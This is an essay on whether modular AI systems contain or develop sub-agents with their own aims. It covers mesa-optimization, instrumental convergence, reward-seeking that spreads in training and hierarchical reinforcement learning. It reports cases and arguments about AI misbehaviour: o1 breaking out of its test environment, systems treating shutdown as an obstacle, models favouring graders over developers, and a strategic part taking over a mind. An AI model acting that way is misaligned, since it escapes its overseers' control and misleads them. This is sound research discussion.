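Nate Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, argues that being good at long tasks is nearly the same property as wanting things. Soares counts an AI as wanting an outcome if it brings the outcome about from many different starting points and despite many different obstacles, whether or not it feels anything. Long tasks in the real world keep producing obstacles that nobody foresaw, so a system that completes them must keep finding new ways to reach the same outcome.

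Length matters because a longer job has more steps that can fail. Suppose each step goes as planned 98% of the time, and a single unrepaired failure ruins the job. The table compares a part that follows its plan regardless of failures with one that notices and repairs nine failures in ten.

| Steps in the job | Chance of success without repairs | Chance of success with repairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 98% |
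| 40 | 45% | 92% |
| 200 | 2% | 67% |

Planning for every failure in advance soon becomes unmanageable because the number of cases multiplies with each step. If each of 20 steps can turn out in three ways, there are about 3.5 billion possible sequences of outcomes. A system that responds to each outcome as it occurs only has to handle the sequence that actually happens.

Naouali, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VLCP*, measured how much it helps an agent to revise its plan as a task unfolds. A language model, GPT-5.5, wrote short programs to control a simulated robot arm in 57 household tasks, such as picking up objects and putting them in drawers. In one condition it wrote a single program at the start. This is close to what *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) calls an open-loop system, which observes once and then follows a predetermined course, although the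 program could still react to changing measurements. In the other condition the model looked at the scene again about ten times per attempt and rewrote the program each time. The robot completed 2 tasks (3.5%) in the first condition and 20 (35.1%) in the second. In a larger set of recorded runs, it went back and lifted the object after 27.3% of its failed grasps. The simulator supplied the objects' positions, and each condition had only one attempt per task, but a tenfold difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

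Other tests of replanning found smaller or less consistent gains. In *Using Language Models as Closed-Loop High-Level Planners for Robotics Applications* (2025), a planner based on GPT-4.1-mini reached its goal in 62% of trials on an easy task when it planned once. Five versions that replanned scored between 58% and 88%. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) reports that agents completed more of their subgoals after exploring a website and revising their plans once, but the revised plans were less like those people had written. For plans in ordinary language, the share of perfect matches fell from 60.6% to 56.1%. This change is small and may be harmless, but a part that adapts to what it finds will do more things its owner did not intend.

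*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* tests a hypothesis closer to Soares's claim, that persistence and adaptability, among other abilities, underlie success at long tasks. Scores on a simple test of adaptability correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems. That fits the claim, but stronger models tend to do better at everything, so the correlation can't show that adaptability causes the higher SWE-bench scores.

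There are also real cases that resemble the missing oak. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares, describes how OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. It concludes more generally that AI systems will become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, because longer tasks require more initiative.

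The argument is weak on which part of the system does the wanting. In Naouali and colleagues' experiment, the model answers about ten separate requests for a program, and a simple loop around it supplies the same goal each time. If the loop supplied a different goal, the model would work toward that instead. Several critics of Soares's essay made this objection, arguing that if a model will find ways around obstacles to any goal it is given, it is not attached to any particular one, and its user can redirect it by changing the request.

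Soares is right that something has to keep returning to the target, but it can be the model and the loop together. That combination is an agent in the sense that it would act differently if its actions had different effects, but it may still be easy to stop or redirect. Soares warns that a system good at overcoming obstacles will treat an attempt to shut it down as one more obstacle. This follows only if the system keeps its old target when its owner gives it a new one. Soares also expects training to produce unintended targets, which is a separate problem. A later review of the essay points out that an AI could want both to finish a long task and to act with integrity, and that integrity could prevail when the two conflict.

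### Money and staying switched on

If a part holds on to its subgoal, it acquires reasons to want other things. Even a part that only wants to finish a staircase needs materials, so it has some use for a bigger budget, and it has some reason to avoid being switched off before it finishes. The same is true of a part responsible for the roof or the wiring. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this pattern instrumental convergence. Certain means, such as resources and self-preservation, would help with a very wide range of goals, so many different intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

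Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that Bostrom's thesis conflates the claim that power, resources and the like would be useful for most goals with the claim that it would be rational for agents to pursue them. The second does not follow from the first. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many things, but Gallow does not try to become one because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail. An AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible shouldn't stop to accumulate resources, since that would delay the delivery. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, also treats the two claims separately.

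A part with a subgoal should seek more resources only when the expected gain outweighs the harm from the delay. Suppose the stair-building agent has a 90% chance of finishing on time, and a larger budget would make that 95%. Asking for the money works half the time, and takes so long that it lowers the chance of finishing by 4 percentage points. The expected gain is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 points, so the agent does better not to ask, although the money would be useful. If its present budget gives it only a 50% chance, and the larger one would still make that 95%, the expected gain is 0.5 × 45 = 22.5 points, and it should ask. The incentive to seek resources is therefore strongest in parts that have difficult subgoals and too few resources to reach them.

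Gallow also investigates what an ideally rational agent would do if its desires were drawn at random from all possible desires. In a single choice between two options, it is equally likely to prefer either one, whatever they are. With more options, or a series of choices, it is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve its desires, and acts that give it more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias toward survival or gathering resources. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) also argues that the convergence thesis has some truth but probably doesn't predict much, except for agents with a good chance of getting absolute or nearly absolute power. Few parts of larger systems have such a chance.

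These results do not carry over directly to subgoals, which are far from random. Engineers and planners assign jobs such as building stairs or fixing software, and most of these jobs require materials, permissions and time. Resources are therefore useful for them more often than for a random desire. But most such jobs also have an end, so a part that needs 15 boards to build stairs gains little from acquiring far more than that.

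### Limiting the pursuit

The AI researcher Rohin Shah objects that the case against sub-agents assumes the parts have long-term goals and optimize them without limit. Shah gives writing a blog post as a counterexample. While writing, Shah thinks about making the post good, and rarely about how it serves any wider aim, but does not recheck every word or compress every sentence as much as possible. Parts could similarly pursue their subgoals with limited time, a restricted set of actions, or only normal strategies.

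If the stair-building agent has only two hours, it has little reason to gather resources that would be useful next week. If it can order only from three approved yards, using an account that holds $3,000, it can't spend the money for the roof. The bank enforces that limit whatever the agent is trying to do. However, as one participant in the discussion of Armstrong's essay noted, stopping a program doesn't ensure that it has little effect afterward. An agent that stops after two hours can leave a standing order at the timber yard.

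The restriction to normal strategies is the hardest to define, because the agent is most valuable when something abnormal has happened. Shah suggests that people may manage this by checking a new strategy against their overall goals before using it. A stair-building agent could phone the usual yards on its own, but ask the rest of the system before using the boards for the kitchen. This works if the agent can recognize which strategies are new and the rest of the system understands their likely consequences.

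Another commenter on *Embedded Agency*, who builds machine-learning models professionally, suggests limiting the output instead. One of this person's models only chooses which items to show a user. A superhumanly intelligent system limited to the same output could not do much harm. The commenter thinks this approach suits parts better than whole AI systems, because engineers control what each part's output affects, and a part may need very little information to do its job.

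We can roughly measure how narrow an output is by counting the bits it supplies. A part that picks one of 1,000 approved staircases supplies about ten bits, since 2^10 is 1,024. It may pick a bad staircase, but it cannot order timber or argue with the client. The model in Naouali and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, writes computer programs, which can do anything the robot's controls allow.

A narrow output can still have large effects if enough people act on it. Gwern observes that navigation apps only list routes, but so many drivers follow them that the apps change traffic and sometimes make it worse. A narrow output also doesn't correct the part's aim. Another participant replied to the commenter that a part which can't receive the full objective will have an incomplete one, however intelligent it is. The narrow output limits how much damage the difference between the two objectives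 can do.

These limits matter little when engineers can foresee the conditions, somebody can easily check the result, and a second attempt is easy. Designing a staircase, choosing a chess move and ranking items on a page are all tasks of this kind. The limits matter a lot when a job is long and its circumstances change, as the 2 successes against 20 with the robot arm suggest. Even then, the stair planner need not monitor the job itself, because the system responsible for the whole house can check the deliveries and ask it for a new design whenever something goes wrong. Each new request adds a delay, which was typically about 19 seconds in Naouali and colleagues' experiment. That is too slow for catching a falling plank but makes no difference when the builders are waiting for timber.

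## Can sub-agents appear that nobody designed?

Engineers can limit a part's time, tools or output only if they know that the part exists. They can list the parts of a house-building program that people wrote by hand. But for a neural network, they choose only the overall structure and a measure of success, and a training process then adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network does well. Nobody decides what each number is for, so the network could contain a planner, or something that pursues an aim, that nobody designed.

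### How a search can find a searcher

Training a network is a search over programs, since each setting of the network's numbers makes it a different program. Training makes small changes to these numbers, keeps the changes that improve the score, and repeats. Many of the possible programs apply fixed rules, but some carry out a search of their own every time they run. If a program that searches gets the best score, training will tend to keep it, although the score does not directly reward searching.

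*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the usual vocabulary for this question. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective represented inside the system. The training process is called the base optimizer. If the program it finds is also an optimizer, that program is called a mesa-optimizer. The definition depends on what happens inside a system, not on what it achieves. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, because the person who designed it did the searching.

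A mesa-optimizer is not necessarily a sub-agent. In ordinary training it is the whole network, and Hubinger and colleagues warn against picturing it as a little agent that emerges inside the network. The network becomes a part only when a larger system uses it, for example when a house-building system trains a network to design stairs. Even then, a network that only searches over staircases and prints the best one is no more an agent than the hand-written staircase search.

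Demski and Garrabrant, writing for MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), think engineers can't avoid the problem by designing every part themselves. Once people have divided a task as far as they know how, they have to rely on trial and error for the rest.

### When searching pays

A few simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so training has no reason to produce a searcher for it. Hubinger and colleagues argue that searchers become more likely as tasks become more varied, and they illustrate this with a small model. It measures optimization in bits, where each bit halves the number of behaviors still under consideration. Training has P bits to spend and must prepare the network for N kinds of situation, each of which requires completely different behavior. It can spend the bits on tuning the network's responses, or it can spend f(x) of them on building a searcher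 that supplies x bits by itself in whatever situation comes up. Each situation then gets

(P − f(x))/N + x

bits in total. Training has to divide its tuning among all N situations, but the searcher applies its full x bits to each one.

Suppose training has 1,000 bits to spend, and each bit of search at run time costs 50 bits to build.

| Kinds of situation | Bits for each if training only tunes responses | Bits for each if training only builds a searcher |
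|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 20 |
| 10 | 100 | 20 |
| 50 | 20 | 20 |
| 200 | 5 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 20 |

With these invented numbers, tuning is better for fewer than 50 kinds of situation and searching is better for more. The advantage of searching is smaller in reality than in this model, because real situations have a lot in common. For example, a network that has learned to fit stairs into one house already has most of what it needs to fit them into another.

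Pressure for compact solutions also favors searchers. A list of left and right turns through a maze with 100,000 junctions takes 100,000 bits, but a general program for solving mazes is far shorter. If training favors short programs strongly enough, it may find the general program even when it uses only one maze. Neural networks have some bias toward simple solutions, though nobody selects them for the shortest possible code.

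A searcher also needs enough computation at run time, and it helps if it can store intermediate results. In 2019, developers typically used vastly more computation to train a network than to run it, so Hubinger and colleagues expected most learned programs to be collections of well-tuned rules. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 now use more computation at run time, working through a problem at length and correcting their own mistakes before they answer.

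Even if a searcher would score best, training may not find it. Training usually improves a network in small steps, and half a search routine may be useless. Training is more likely to find a searcher in a larger network, because larger networks can represent more programs. Training a network to predict people may also help, since people plan, and a network that can model their planning may be able to reuse that machinery for its own planning. Developers can make a learned searcher less useful by writing the search themselves, as they did for the strongest chess and Go programs of the time.

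### Why the aim tends to be an easier one

Developers choose the base objective, which is the score that training uses. If training produces a searcher, they do not choose the objective inside the network, which affects the score only through the behavior it leads to. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to find doors in mazes where every door is red. Heading for doors and heading for red things earn the same reward, so the reward does not favor either one. In a building with blue doors and red fire extinguishers, an agent that heads for red things will go to the extinguishers, navigating as well as before.

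Some of the aims that fit the training data are also easier to pursue than the real one. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but people mostly care about things like food, company and avoiding pain. A child who cared only about having descendants would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers the chance of reproducing twenty years later, but a child who dislikes pain can skip that calculation. Similarly, a network with a good stand-in for the base objective can use its computation to find better plans. Demski and Garrabrant add that the program must simplify the problem somehow, since repeating the original search would be pointless. A learned objective therefore differs from the overall goal for much the same reason that a deliberately chosen subgoal does.

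A goal that stands in for another can stop working when conditions change. A cleaning robot might come to seek dust in its vacuum cleaner, because vacuuming the floor was the easiest way to get dust during training. If it later discovers the soil in a potted plant, it may vacuum that up instead of cleaning the floor.

Networks also tend to learn to pursue a stand-in before they learn to pursue the base objective. A network can benefit from learning how its actions affect the stand-in before it learns how the stand-in relates to the base objective. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expected that networks would often move closer to the base objective only later, if at all. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes this sequence in an agent that learns to find cheese on a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the training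 episodes and at a random place in the rest. At first the agent moved up and left with equal probability. It then learned to head for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could, and finally learned to go straight to the cheese.

The stand-in goal of reaching the corner was temporary here because going there often didn't lead the agent to the cheese. If the cheese had always been in the corner, the reward would not have favored learning anything else. We can't tell from the agent's movements whether it searched for a route or had learned which way to go from each square.

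Varied training can therefore correct a stand-in, but testing cannot always show whether it has. Demski and Garrabrant consider programs that should only ever print 1, where a single 0 is a disaster and nobody can understand the code. Some programs print 1 for a very long time before their first 0. To be certain that a random program of length L will never print 0, a tester would have to wait as long as the slowest program of that length takes to print its first 0. That wait grows faster with L than any function a computer can calculate. This is a worst case, and it assumes that nobody can look inside the program, which researchers can now do to some extent with neural networks.

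### What researchers have found inside networks

The most detailed evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. One wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so thinking ahead helps. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that learned the game from 250 million moves. Its developers gave it no explicit model of how the game works and no planning routine.

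Bush and colleagues used linear probes, very simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted whether the player would later step there and from which direction. Another predicted whether a box would leave the square and in which direction. These probes did far better than probes given only the board, so the network had probably computed this information. Together, the predictions formed routes that linked boxes to targets. The network appeared to extend these routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and to replace routes that turned out to be blocked. The predicted routes became more accurate when the researchers made the player stand still for five moves before starting.

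They then tried to change the network's plan by adding signals to its activity. In 200 levels where the player could take a short or a long path, they added one signal that meant "never step here" along the short path and another that pointed toward the long one. The network took the long path and solved the level in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they altered. With random signals of similar strength, it did so in 28% to 34% of cases. In another 200 levels, where the choice was between two ways to push a box, the success rates were 56% to 81%, compared with 4% to 32% for random signals.

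These experiments provide strong evidence of planning, and the plans contain subgoals, such as getting a particular box to a particular target. This makes the network a good candidate for a mesa-optimizer. However, the evidence that it evaluates its plans comes mainly from examples, and Bush and colleagues did not identify an internal objective it uses to score them. They also did not report a sub-agent with its own aim, and their experiments did not test for one. They renewed the "never step here" signal at every step, so the results don't show whether the network would have kept to the new plan without it.

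Planning may also appear in less artificial tasks. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) trained networks to explore simulated landscapes, find food and survive. The networks developed organized ways of exploring, remembered patches of food and showed signs of planning. This is evidence of a planning process too, but not of a separate part with its own aim.

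Networks can also learn to represent subgoals just by predicting what others do. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, trained small networks to predict the next action of agents that visited colored places in a certain order. Some agents moved on a grid, and others controlled a simulated four-legged robot. The training data did not include the agents' destinations, but a probe could read the current destination from the activity of the network that predicted moves on the grid, and its confidence increased as the agent moved. The network represented the subgoal of the agent it was predicting, rather than a subgoal of its own.

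Kobayashi and colleagues turned these predictions into behavior. For each destination, they trained a small controller that adjusted the network's activity partway through its layers. When a controller was on, the network produced the actions needed to reach that controller's destination. By switching controllers on in the right order, the researchers solved tasks that were longer than any in the training data and that combined destinations in new ways.

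They then added a second network, a metacontroller, which learned to generate controllers and switch between them without anyone labeling the destinations. Its switches matched the agents' changes of destination almost perfectly. They then trained the system to complete new sequences, rewarding it only for finishing a whole sequence. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which varies one action at a time, failed because a random attempt succeeded only about once in a million. The metacontroller tried out different destinations instead and learned to solve the tasks, which none of the comparison methods did within a million episodes.

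The predictor had therefore learned useful subgoals that nobody specified. But the researchers built the part that chose among those subgoals and gave it a reward to pursue, so the predictor did not contain an undesigned sub-agent.

Kobayashi and colleagues also cite Anthropic's 2025 research, which they consider compelling evidence that a large language model plans ahead when it writes rhyming poems. If a model settles on a rhyme and then writes a line that leads to it, the rhyme is a represented subgoal and writing toward it is a short piece of planning. But a subgoal that lasts for one line is not evidence that the model contains a part with a lasting aim.

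### What varied training encourages

The Sokoban player learned to plan for the one game it practiced. Training on many different tasks might also encourage an aim that carries over between them.

Training can make a trait more common even if nobody rewards the trait itself. Biologists describe how selection changes a population with the Price equation, and *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies it to AI models. In its simplest form, the change in the average level of a trait z over one round of selection is

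Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄,

where w is the reward, w̄ is the average reward, and the covariance measures how far the trait and the reward go together. Suppose half of a model's answers include some reasoning about how a grader will judge them. Of these answers, 60% are correct, compared with 40% of the others. If training reproduces answers in proportion to their reward, the share with such reasoning rises to 60% after one round and about 98% after ten. *Trait Hitchhiking* tested the equation on a small simulated model whose reward depended on the quality of its actions, with a trait that was merely correlated with quality. The equation predicted the spread of the trait very well.

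Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents another mathematical framework, this one for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. The researchers tested it on different models and training setups. They hope developers can address the causes of harmful traits by identifying the pressures that spread them.

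A separate essay, *Physics of RL*, proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Counting practice attempts shows why. If a model makes 10,000 attempts in a single environment, it can practice a trick that works only there 10,000 times. If it spreads those attempts evenly over 1,000 environments, it can practice each local trick only about ten times, but it can still practice a strategy that works everywhere 10,000 times.

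The essay explores some conditions for this in a toy model where each attempt either involves reasoning about the reward or doesn't. If reward-seeking gives an advantage on average, and what the model learns about it transfers between environments at least as well as other skills do, it becomes dominant once training is varied enough. The rarer it is at the start, the more variety this requires. The essay describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic, including that ordinary improvement at a task never helps a model that is thinking about its reward. One reader pointed out that arithmetic is useful in many environments but is not reward-seeking. Varied training may therefore favor many harmless general skills.

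The experimental evidence is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported on versions of o3 from different stages of training. They taught each version that its grader favored one thing and its users or developers wanted another, and found that later versions followed the grader's preference more. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate this with Olmo 3, an open model, but did not find the effect. Reinforcement learning may encourage reward-seeking in some models but not all.

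A model that seeks reward could become a sub-agent if a larger system used it as a part. Suppose a house-building system assigns such a model to build a staircase and grades the result with an automatic checker. The model would then aim to satisfy the checker, which nobody designed it to do and which only partly overlaps with building good stairs.

### If one part starts to push

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an AI alignment researcher, considers what might happen if an aim of this kind appeared in a mind that otherwise had none. The mind is very capable, meaning it could help someone achieve many difficult goals, but it does not push strongly toward any goal itself. Benson-Tilsen doubts that such a mind is possible but assumes it is for the sake of argument. In this scenario, some part of the mind then starts to act strategically, picking whatever actions it predicts will lead to a certain long-term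 outcome, in any area where it can act.

The other parts are useful for achieving goals, so the strategic part can use them for its own goals. Benson-Tilsen argues that they won't resist, because they don't push for anything and resisting would itself be a strong push. Each part it recruits makes the strategic part better at recruiting others. Benson-Tilsen compares this to a wildfire. Dry wood can build up harmlessly in a forest for years, but the more there is, the further a fire will spread once something lights it.

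If this is right, building a system from non-agentic parts would be safe only as long as every part stayed non-agentic, and making the parts more capable would increase the damage if one became agentic. Benson-Tilsen says the argument is far from watertight and suggests one way it might fail. Selection for creativity may favor minds that stay open to new ideas, and such minds might also have ways to stop any one part from taking over and shutting out the others.

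The argument also assumes, without enough support, that what is true of the whole is true of its parts. One commenter objected that even if a mind as a whole makes goals achievable without pushing for any, the same need not be true of each part. Some parts may push in opposite directions and cancel out, but they could still resist a newcomer. The abilities of the whole might also depend on all the parts working together, so that a newcomer couldn't use any single part.

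Benson-Tilsen accepted the gap but thought the conclusion would usually hold. A car that moves under its own power has parts that store, transform and release energy, and someone could take them out and use them elsewhere. A mind could in principle be so tangled that none of its parts could be used separately, but Benson-Tilsen thinks minds strongly tend to develop distinct, reusable parts. This addresses whether a newcomer could use the other parts, but not whether some of them would resist.

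A system also doesn't need goals to resist a takeover. Non-agentic parts could have fixed barriers between them, such as rules about which part may send requests to which. Computer viruses can spread through a network of machines that have no goals, but ordinary access controls stop many of them. Benson-Tilsen would presumably reply that a capable strategic part will look for ways around fixed barriers. To close off all of these ways, the rest of the mind would have to understand a lot about how such takeovers work, and the part attempting one could then use that knowledge. How much barriers help therefore depends on how capable the strategic part already is when it first encounters them.

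The experiment by Kobayashi and colleagues is some evidence that a new part can use a network's existing abilities. They attached a metacontroller, which had a reward to pursue, to a network that had only learned to predict. The metacontroller got the network to carry out long tasks that ordinary reinforcement learning had failed to teach it. However, the researchers gave the metacontroller direct access to the network's internal activity and kept the network's settings fixed while the metacontroller learned. When they trained both together from scratch, the metacontroller usually didn't learn to switch between subgoals, and its success rate on the new tasks stayed close to zero.

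## What must a subgoal take into account about the overall goal?

A part can make the overall result worse without having a hidden aim, if the subgoal its designers chose for it leaves out something the overall goal depends on.

Suppose a robot has to reach a destination elsewhere in a building, and one part of its program handles getting out of the room. The left door is 3 steps from the robot and 10 from the destination. The right door is 5 steps from the robot and 4 from the destination. If the part minimizes only the steps needed to leave the room, it will choose the left door, and the robot will walk 13 steps instead of 9. The part achieves its subgoal as well as possible, but the subgoal doesn't account for the distance from each door to the destination.

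### The best parts and the best whole

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) defines two standards for a system divided into parts. The system is recursively optimal if each part does its own subtask as well as possible, given how the parts below it behave. It is hierarchically optimal if the whole system earns the highest total reward the division allows. The 13-step route is recursively optimal, but only the 9-step route is hierarchically optimal.

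Even a hierarchically optimal system can do worse than the best possible one. Suppose the room also has a hatch that would get the robot to its destination in 7 steps, but the division into parts lets the robot leave only by a door. Then 9 steps is still the best that the division allows.

Dietterich's method aims only for recursive optimality, so that a learner can solve each part without knowing where the system will use it. A routine for reaching the nearest door works in any room, whatever the robot does next. It can also ignore the destination, and ignoring irrelevant variables produced much of the saving in the five-room building. Because the routine ignores the destination, it is easy to learn and reuse, but it also takes the nearest door when another would make the whole trip shorter.

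We can fix this by scoring the part on where it leaves the robot as well as on how fast it gets there. The exit value of a state is how much finishing there is worth to the overall goal. If each step scores −1, the left door has an exit value of −10 and the right door has one of −4. Reaching the left door takes 3 steps, for a total of −3 − 10 = −13, and reaching the right door takes 5, for a total of −5 − 4 = −9, so the part now goes right. The part needs only these two exit values, and still has no map of the rest of the building.

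These numbers can be rough. The true exit value of the right-hand door is 6 higher than that of the left-hand door, but the part will choose the right-hand door as long as the difference it is given is more than 2. Adding the same amount to both exit values doesn't change the choice.

Good enough exit values can still be hard to find. An earlier method, by Dean and Lin, starts with guesses, solves all the parts, works out what each exit is worth, and repeats. It eventually reaches hierarchical optimality, but solving the parts so many times can take as long as solving the undivided problem. Dietterich therefore relies on the programmer to supply the values, and in practice used a coarse rule that gives 0 for finishing in any goal state and a large penalty, such as −100, for finishing anywhere else. This stops a part from giving up early, but it gives the left and right doors the same value.

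A careless definition of "finished" can cause a detour, but it can also keep the robot from ever reaching the goal. Dietterich describes two connected rooms with a goal in the right-hand one. Suppose the part of the agent that handles the left-hand room finishes when the robot leaves that room, and the part that handles the right-hand room finishes when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves. From most places in the right-hand room, a door is closer than the goal, so the second part sends the robot back out. The two parts can pass the robot back and forth forever, each completing its own task every time.

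According to Dietterich, earlier researchers had not noticed the problem with recursive optimality because they had studied subtasks that can end in only one state, and so can't choose an ending that is worse for the overall goal.

### How much a part has to know

ALisp is a programming language in which a programmer writes part of a robot's program and leaves some choices for a learner to fill in. It values each choice u in a situation ω as the sum of three expected rewards:

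Q(ω, u) = Q_r(ω, u) + Q_c(ω, u) + Q_e(ω, u).

Q_r is the reward while the robot carries out the choice, Q_c is the reward from then until the current subroutine ends, and Q_e is all reward after that. The values for the robot's first step in the room are as follows.

| First step | During the step | Rest of the way to the door | After the door | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toward the left door | −1 | −2 | −10 | −13 |
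| Toward the right door | −1 | −4 | −4 | −9 |

Dietterich's decomposition has only the first two terms, plus any exit values that the programmer supplies. Marthi, Russell and Andre (2012) explain in *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition* that a system that leaves out Q_e may behave badly, but that Q_e can be hard to learn. It covers all later rewards, so it can depend on almost everything in the world, while the other two terms depend only on a few local facts. If Q_e depends on ten features with ten possible values each, there are ten billion combinations to learn. Learning it can use up much of the effort saved by dividing the task into parts.

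The main example is a simulated taxi that chooses which passengers to serve. Some passengers pay more, and some want to go to remote places, which leaves the taxi badly placed for its next customer. A learner that ignored exit values was too willing to drive generous passengers there. This lowered its earnings only slightly in a world of 36 squares and two passengers, so ignoring exit values is not always a serious mistake.

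Marthi and colleagues avoid the dilemma in many cases by dividing the knowledge differently. The parent routine passes its child a function V that gives the value of each state in which the child might finish. The child learns only how likely its choices are to lead to each of those states, and calculates

Q_e(ω, u) = Σ P(ω′ | ω, u) · V(ω′), summed over the possible exit states ω′.

The probabilities are often simple. A routine that drives a taxi to a given address nearly always ends with the taxi there and everything else unchanged.

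The function V can also leave out a lot. It needs to cover only variables that "the parent cares about and the child affects". For example, if a taxi driver owns shares, the stock market may change their wealth during a trip, but the route they choose doesn't affect the market. That change is the same for every route, so it doesn't affect which one is best.

Marthi and colleagues tested this by adding road tolls that depend on traffic. When traffic changed once per passenger, the taxi's choice of passenger had no effect on later tolls. A learner that ignored traffic when choosing passengers learned as quickly as it had without the tolls, while one that tried to predict traffic had trouble learning to choose reliably. When traffic changed at every time step, a long trip could lead to higher tolls afterward. Even then, the routine that served a passenger had to predict only when and where the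 trip would end, because the parent could work out the tolls from that.

In the house-building system, the part that designs stairs would need information about the value of finishing a day earlier, using less floor space or leaving some oak over, but not about the roof tiles. This makes precise MIRI's looser requirement that a subgoal should "point back" to the main goal without putting a second house-builder inside the first.

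The method works less well when one part can ruin the overall goal. Marthi and colleagues add cliffs to the taxi's world, and falling off one puts the taxi permanently out of service. Whether a well-paid trip through the mountains is worth the risk depends on how much the taxi would otherwise go on to earn. The parent must pass this information down, though it can do so as a single value for surviving. Similarly, a stair-building part that could burn down the house would need an estimate of the house's value.

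Marthi and colleagues found no treatment that was both exact and compact for problems with cliffs and traffic that changes at every step. The taxi might take a slow, safe road unless traffic became so heavy that the higher tolls outweighed the risk of falling. Its finishing time then depends on the traffic, even though traffic never slows it down. They suggest approximating such cases with a few typical scenarios, such as not being in a hurry now but being in one at the next fork.

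### When a subtask can't be interrupted

An exit value can also go out of date. If somebody locks the corridor behind the right door while the robot is crossing the room, a part that always finishes what it started will go to that door anyway.

Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, separate two losses that come from always running subtasks to the end. In their example, a robot must get around an obstacle and picks subgoals exactly five steps away. The left route takes 12 steps, but a square just before the first subgoal throws the robot two squares forward half the time, past the subgoal. A robot that must finish its subtask then walks back to the subgoal and gains nothing. A robot that can choose again after every step keeps going and arrives in 10 steps when thrown forward, so it averages 11.

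The second loss is larger and comes from learning the wrong plan. The route on the right has a square that half the time carries the robot to within five steps of the goal. A robot that can choose again after every step can walk onto this square and, if nothing happens, step off and on until it works. On average this takes one step to reach the square, two steps of retrying and five steps to the goal, for a total of eight. But this plan is bad for a robot that has to finish each subtask, because that robot would have to walk back from wherever the square put it.

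| Average steps to the goal | Must finish each subtask | Can choose again after every step |
|---|---|---|
| Plan learned for finishing each subtask | 12 | 11 |
| Plan learned for choosing again | 14 | 8 |

In Liu and Jing's experiments, switching between subtasks often saved much more than a single step. In a simulated building of four rooms, each move had a one-in-three chance of being replaced by a random one. With eight subtasks to choose from, a learner that had to finish each one it started needed an average of 28.9 steps to reach the goal. Letting the same learner switch partway through reduced this to 23.4, and a learner trained with switching in mind needed 16.8. For a simulated ant-like robot, switching raised the success rate from 49.1% to 72.1% in an unpredictable environment, but only from 91.7% to 94.0% in a more predictable one.

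Finishing subtasks still helped during training. Learners that reconsidered their choice of subtask after every step from the start of training did worse, because they kept abandoning subtasks before learning to complete them. Liu and Jing's better methods finish subtasks while gathering experience, but they learn, or later act, as if they could drop a subtask at any time.

Liu and Jing prove that in a two-level system, if the top level has learned to choose optimally, the freedom to choose again never lowers the expected reward. With more levels, it can lower the reward, because the middle levels may pursue different rewards from the top level. None of the parts in these experiments tries to avoid interruption. A sub-agent that cares about stairs might, and Liu and Jing's framework does not address that.

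### Prices instead of goals

Exit values get complicated when several parts use the same resources, because what one part leaves unused is available to the others. Often a single per-unit value for each resource can replace most of this information.

Suppose that 6 units of timber are available to build a house. Using x units in the stairs adds 12x − x² to the house's value, and using y units in the roof adds 8y − y². Each additional unit in either part adds less than the one before. The value of the stairs alone is highest at x = 6, so a stair-builder that takes all the timber it can use leaves none for the roof, and the house is worth 36.

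If the system instead charges each part a price λ per unit, the stair-builder maximizes 12x − x² − λx, which gives x = (12 − λ)/2. The roof-builder maximizes 8y − y² − λy, which gives y = (8 − λ)/2. Together they ask for 10 − λ units, which equals the 6 available when the price is 4. The stairs get 4 units, worth 32, and the roof gets 2, worth 12. The total of 44 is the most 6 units can produce, because the last bit of timber adds value at the same rate in both places, so moving some from one to the other would lose value.

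The price of 4 is the shadow price of timber, meaning how much one more unit of this shared resource would add to the overall goal. Strictly, it applies to small amounts, such as an extra tenth of a unit, which would raise the total by about 0.4. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents. It counts the cost of each token (a short piece of text that a model reads or writes) as its purchase price plus a charge for the delay it causes.

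The mathematics works by moving the shared limit out of the parts' separate problems. *Dynamic Driver Allocation Under Latent Demand Regimes* (2026) uses the same step to divide a limited number of drivers among stores. Charging each store for its drivers splits one large problem into a separate problem for each store. For the timber, the sum of the separate problems is

L(λ) = max over x of (12x − x² − λx) + max over y of (8y − y² − λy) + 6λ.

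At any price, L(λ) is at least the best total value that the 6 units can produce. The table shows what happens at different prices.
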